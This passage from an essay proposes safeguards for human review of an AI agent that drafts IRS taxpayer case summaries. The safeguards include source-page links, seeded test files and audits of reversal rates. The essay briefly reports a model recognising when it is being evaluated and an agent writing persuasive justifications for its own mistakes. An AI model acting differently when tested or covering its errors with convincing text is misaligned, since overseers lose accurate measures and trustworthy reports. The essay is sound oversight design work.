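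Overruling machines more often does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decided on bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, reports a similar pattern at 15 companies that tested job applicants. Managers who hired against the test results more often ended up with employees who left sooner.

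Both studies measure success by the outcome the algorithm was meant to predict, which favors the algorithm. A manager may have valued something other than how long a recruit stayed. Still, many of the overrides seem to have been based on impressions that deserved little weight.

The 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm appear to have made more use of relevant information it lacked. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault produced wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

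Independent information is a plausible reason why reviewers did well in these cases and badly elsewhere. The IRS pilot could take that information away if the agent reads the reply and the employee reads only the agent's summary, because the employee would then know only what the summary includes.

### What a real review requires

The employee therefore needs the taxpayer's own documents. Each statement in the summary should link to the page it comes from, and the file should list every page received, including any the agent could not read. The mailroom's scanning system should produce that list, because an agent that overlooked a letter would probably leave it off its own list too. The IRS could also send the list to the taxpayer before the decision. The woman in Thornhill's example knows what she sent and would notice that her employer's letter was missing. The IRS's Taxpayer Bill of Rights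 already promises that the agency will promptly and fairly consider the documents people send in response to its actions.

An agent told to "build a case," in Clifford's phrase, may look for evidence of fraud and arrange the file around it. The IRS could have the agent also set out the best innocent explanation, with the pages that support it. This would help a hurried employee, who would still need to read the original documents because the agent could overlook the same letter in both accounts.

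Managers have to allow time for reading when they set the number of cases. If checking the main documents adds 10 minutes per case in the earlier example, each case takes 20 minutes and the employee decides 24 a day. That is half as many as the agent makes possible without the check, but still 50 percent more than before the agent was introduced. Software can record whether the employee opened the documents and for how long. Opening a document doesn't prove that the employee read it, but deciding a case without opening the reply is clear evidence that the employee didn't check it.

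Employees must also be free to reject what the agent proposes, send a file back, ask the taxpayer another question or release a refund. Disagreeing with the agent should take the same effort as agreeing. Formal authority is not enough if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a manager's signature, which is roughly what Michigan's consultants proposed. The hotline staff in Allegheny County overrode bad scores despite such a rule, but an agency shouldn't count on its employees doing the same.

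Giving reasons is one way to equalise it. The employee should write, for acceptances as well as rejections, which document settled the case and why. This might also discourage overrides based on a vague impression, the kind that seem to have served the judges and hiring managers badly. The agent must not draft these reasons. A language model can write a persuasive justification for either outcome, as Sharma's agent did for its mistakes, so a well-written paragraph from the agent is no evidence that a person thought about the case. (IRS revenue agents already have AI that writes first drafts of audit reports, according to PYMNTS.)

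None of this guarantees that employees pay attention. An agency can measure their attention by mixing test files with known answers into the ordinary queue. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. The IRS could prepare files whose summaries omit a decisive letter that is in the original pages. If employees found the letter in 30 out of 50 such files, the agency would estimate that they catch about 60 percent of these omissions, give or take 14 percentage points. The files must be fictitious or copies of closed cases, so that no one loses a refund when an employee fails the test.

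The agency also needs to test the agent, which is harder if the agent can tell when it is being tested. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. If an agent behaves more carefully in obvious tests, the agency will overestimate how carefully it handles real files. The seeded files therefore have to look like the rest of the queue, with bad scans and rambling letters.

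Finally, an agency should track how often employees reverse the agent and how often later checks reverse the employees. If employees agree with 99 percent of proposals, the agent may be excellent or the employees may have stopped reading. Independent checks of randomly chosen cases can show which is true. If the checks find that 5 percent of the agent's proposals were wrong and employees had rejected only 1 percent, the employees caught at most one error in five. For a random sample, the agency could also have employees decide from the documents before they see the agent's summary. The difference between these decisions and the usual ones would show how much the summaries sway employees, and the independent checks would show whether the summaries make decisions more or less accurate.

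Appeals are a poor substitute for these checks. Taxpayers who don't know that the employee never saw their letter have little reason to complain about it, and the reversal rate doesn't include people who don't appeal. The checkers also have to start with the original mail, because if they review only the file the agent built, they will approve every decision that was correct on the pages the agent included.
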